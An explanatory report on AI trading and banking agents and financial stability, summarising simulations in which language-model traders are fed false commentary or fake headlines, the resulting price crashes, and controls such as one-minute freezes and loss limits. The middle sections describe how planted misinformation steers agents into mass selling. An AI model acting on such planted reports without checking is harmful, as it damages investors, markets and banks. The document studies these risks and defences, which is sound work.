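(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

where *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance for one agent, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but the second doesn't change.

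To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market situations with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The variance was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below 0.010 for a group, however large. Even thousands of such agents would therefore cancel out only about as much of this behaviour as two independent agents would.

Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. A pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a developer together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on how capability was measured. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself, so a bank that buys from several suppliers may get less variety than it expects. This evidence is limited because the 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they aren't independent observations. Agreement also isn't always a fault,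 since two good models may both respond sensibly to an analyst's view.

Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may detect the same patterns because they learned from overlapping data. Training models to give answers that people prefer may also make the models more alike. The experiments did not test either explanation.

They then simulated trading in one stock for 100 rounds. Its true value was $100 at first, rose to $120 after about a third of the rounds, and fell to $90 after about two thirds. A market maker quoted the prices at which others could buy and sell, and always kept them 0.5% apart. The other participants were language models and "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. Each language model saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the stock's value.

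Replacing noise traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value when there was no misleading commentary. In a second experiment, every model also read eight comments each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and conflicting. In the hostile version, all eight claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure.

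| Model | Average pricing error with only models trading, no added commentary | Orders in the right direction, neutral comments | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Flash Lite in the first test) | $1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.10 | 100% | 42% |

When the comments were false and only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders. The error grew as more models took part, because they all made the same mistake.

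Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst in both tests, but three models are too few to establish that capability was the cause. The models also differed in how much they traded on mispricing. For each dollar of it, Gemini increased its orders by about 1.5 shares and Sonnet by about 1.15, which explains the ranking when there were no false comments. Each simulated market contained only one model, so the tests didn't show whether a mixture of models would be safer.

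A real market has many related stocks, and investors who can profit by buying when a price is too low. In this simulation, noise traders never bought for that reason, and no honest commentary contradicted the false claims. The study is good evidence that shared misinformation can make helpful traders harmful, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen on a real stock exchange.

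### What trading agents do after a false headline

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs for trading agents on whether they could anticipate a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover. None got full credit on any of the four, and 12 got no credit on at least one. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. The most popular system, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Wang and Saxena then ran a simulation that includes traders who buy when the price is below value and sell when it is above.

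A paper may leave out safeguards that a working system has, so Wang and Saxena also checked the seven designs whose code was public. None had code outside the model that enforced a limit on losses or position size. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk agent and the automatic loss limit that its paper described. These are research prototypes whose released code cannot send orders to a broker, but developers could copy the designs into products that can.

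The researchers then showed three current models a fake, unsourced report that a company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their 300 shares. All three also sold every time after reading a version of a fake press release that had briefly cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 2000.

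The researchers also tested a hoax from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently recognized the old hoax but did not question a similar report that was new to it.

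Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in a $100 stock to see how these decisions would affect a market. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and followed the choices measured in the first test. With 100 DeepSeek agents, a fake headline caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The 200 agents held just 60,000 shares in total, but they usually caused a larger fall because they all sold within four minutes.

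Agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. A large sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, by 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell when prices fell. Luna's agents ignored price changes that came without a headline, so they did not deepen the fall.

Mixing the three models did little to prevent a crash after the headline. With 200 agents, a crash still occurred in 92% of runs. Spreading out the agents' decisions over time helped more. When each agent acted on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

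The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. It compares the current price with the average over the past five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough to pull that average down too. A faster rule outside the model, which froze orders after a sharp one-minute fall, worked better. Combined with a limit that stopped any agent with large losses from trading, it kept the average fall after the headline to about 1.1%.

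The loss limit had to halt an agent's trading but leave its shares unsold. When Wang and Saxena used a conventional stop-loss, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led the price to fall by more than half. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A control that protects one investor can therefore make a crash worse when every agent uses it.

The simulated market resembles the market for a thinly traded stock more than the market for a large company's shares. In a simulated market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported by September. But to cause such a crash, all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock, follow the same model's decisions and sell everything at once. The simulation is therefore better evidence of which controls work than of how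 likely a crash is.

### When copies of one model disagree

In a 2025 working paper, economists connected with the European Central Bank (ECB) found that identical agents don't always act alike. In their simulation, investors choose whether to withdraw from a mutual fund that may fail if too many others leave. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the paper, which does not represent the bank's official view.

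Some investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much each choice tends to pay. Withdrawing gave them a small but certain return, while staying could leave them with nothing. Each loss from staying lowered their estimate of its return, and eventually all of them withdrew even when the fund was sound.

Language models never withdrew when economic conditions were good. In middling conditions, where withdrawing made sense only if others withdrew too, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy made these predictions more similar, because it gave the copies a reason to choose one answer.

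The simulation uses a simple game instead of a market with many funds, banks and assets, although the economists think it also applies to bank runs. Together with the two trading studies, it suggests that agents running on the same model are most likely to act alike when evidence such as a convincing headline or a better interest rate clearly favors one choice.

### Could agents cause a bank run?

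Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, raised the possibility of an "agentic bank run" in September 2026. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* warned that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash automatically into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%, compared with a national average of 0.1% for checking accounts. If every household did this, Slok argued, banks could lose much of the cheap deposits they use to make loans, according to the Chinese news report 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了* (2026). Apollo sells investments that compete with bank deposits, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

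Suppose an American bank holds $100 billion in deposits. Agents manage 30% of the money and withdraw half of what they manage, so $15 billion leaves. The bank has $10 billion in cash and must raise the other $5 billion by selling government bonds or borrowing against them. If the bonds are worth 10% less than the bank paid for them, selling enough to raise $5 billion would cause a loss of about $560 million.

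The speed of the withdrawals matters more than their total. If they were spread over a year, they would come to $1.25 billion a month, and the bank could cover much of that from loan repayments. It would still become less profitable. If it replaced $15 billion that cost 0.1% with funding at 4%, it would pay an extra $585 million a year in interest. If the money left in one day, the bank would have little time to raise the cash.

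Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits in a single day in March 2023, according to Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking’s Trust Infrastructure*. That was about a quarter of its deposits, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026). The invented bank would lose a smaller share. For it to lose the same share, the agents would have to move 83% of the money they manage.

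The run on Silicon Valley Bank happened without AI agents. The bank had just announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, and more than 90% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. Many depositors were young companies in the same network, advised by the same investors, which led them to act alike. AI agents that share a model could have a similar effect on depositors who have never met.

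Savers looking for better interest rates have usually moved their money much more slowly than savers in a panic. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that Chinese savers moved $268 billion into Yu'e Bao, a money-market fund, between 2013 and 2017. In *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, Beliūnas (2026) writes that most of the cash in Slok's scenario would never leave the banking system, so banks' profits would fall before their deposits did. When a saver switches banks, the new bank can lend the money out or lend it back to the old bank. In a panic, though, the new bank may refuse to lend to a bank that it expects to fail.

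Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to panic. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership, far more than most households hold. But insured customers still have reason to move their money for a higher interest rate, and large business deposits often exceed the limit. In a 2025 essay for Fintech Takes, Todd Phillips imagines agents that manage uninsured deposits and are told to minimise losses. Each agent reads the bank's financial statements and independently decides to withdraw, and the combined withdrawals cause a run.

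Transfer limits can slow withdrawals. If the $30 billion in the hypothetical case belongs to three million customers, each has an average of $10,000 under an agent's control. With a limit of $2,500 a day, moving half of that would take two days. Banks' blocks on outside agents would slow withdrawals further. But businesses usually have higher limits, and a bank that suddenly lowers its limits may frighten customers into leaving.

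Customers' inertia may protect banks' deposits less in a few years than it does today. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that inertia and technical hurdles make it unlikely that agents will move all consumers' deposits elsewhere soon. When an analyst raised the possibility in June, PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, laughed, according to Banking Dive. But bank executives have an interest in reassuring investors, and agents are meant to do what busy customers put off. JPMorgan has tested an AI tool that moves customers' spare cash into the bank's own higher-yielding products, according to CeFPro's *Bank executives push back against AI deposit flight fears*. Such a tool could help a bank keep the customer even if it loses the low-interest deposit.

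Competition between models might also prevent every agent from leaving at once. It would help most when the right choice is unclear, as in the ECB simulation. But if one account pays 4% and a similar one pays 0.1%, different models would probably all recommend the first.

### What would turn a failure into a crisis

Each of these paths would need other safeguards to fail before it threatened the whole financial system.

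| Path | Related FSB vulnerability | What else would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sell the same investments | Correlated markets | Trading controls fail, buyers stay away, and firms with large debts have to sell other assets |
| A model supplier fails | Dependence on a few suppliers | The failure stops critical services for days, and banks have no working substitute |
| Agents spread or act on a false report | Weak data and governance; cyberattacks if criminals planted it | Firms act before checking, and the report concerns a bank or market that is already fragile |
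| Agents look for better interest rates | Correlated behaviour | Many banks lose deposits faster than they can replace them, and cannot borrow enough |
| Agents leave a troubled bank | Correlated behaviour | The bank cannot raise cash in time, and depositors fear that similar banks will fail too |

A run on a bank that is already weak is the most plausible route to a systemic crisis. Most of this has already happened without AI. In 2023, Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and the American government protected all deposits at both to stop the panic from spreading. The authorities made that decision over a weekend, and agents could leave them less time to make a similar one. Barr also warned in November that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond.

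A bank run could start with a false alarm. In the 2026 slides for his lecture *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson compares a deepfake of a failing bank with a hoax in 1814, when a man in uniform brought false news of Napoleon's death and the London market rose. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes a run that starts when criminals take over a visible group of accounts. Frightened customers withdraw their money, and companies' automated cash-management systems respond to the same risk alerts without waiting for a person to decide. A sound bank could survive either event if it had arranged in advance to borrow from the central bank against its assets. Silicon Valley Bank had not made enough of its assets available as collateral when the run on it began.

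A stock-market crash caused by agents is less likely to become a crisis by itself. The 2010 Flash Crash erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but prices mostly recovered within the hour. A longer fall could do more damage if it forced investors who had borrowed money to sell bonds and other assets too. None of the three simulations includes this kind of borrowing, so they can't show how often a crash would spread.

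Supplier failures are probably the most likely of these events, but most would be temporary. They would be more serious if banks had replaced the staff who could do the work by hand, or if the supplier failed during a run and customers couldn't reach their accounts. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. A bank without them could be slow to stop a faulty model and to warn others that use it.

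Agents that move deposits to get better rates would be more likely to reduce banks' profits gradually than to cause a sudden collapse. This could become dangerous if interest rates rose quickly, because the rise would lower the value of banks' bonds and give agents a reason to move deposits at the same time.

Central banks and advisory bodies have linked several of these dangers. A December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, cited by Ross and colleagues, warned that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. According to EconoTimes, ECB vice president Boris Vujčić pointed to concentrated technology providers and cyber threats in November 2026.

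The ECB bulletin suggests that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. For deposits, they mainly need to know what share agents can move without anyone's approval. The invented bank's 30% is an assumption, and a real bank would struggle to measure its own share because an agent using a customer's password can look the same as the customer.
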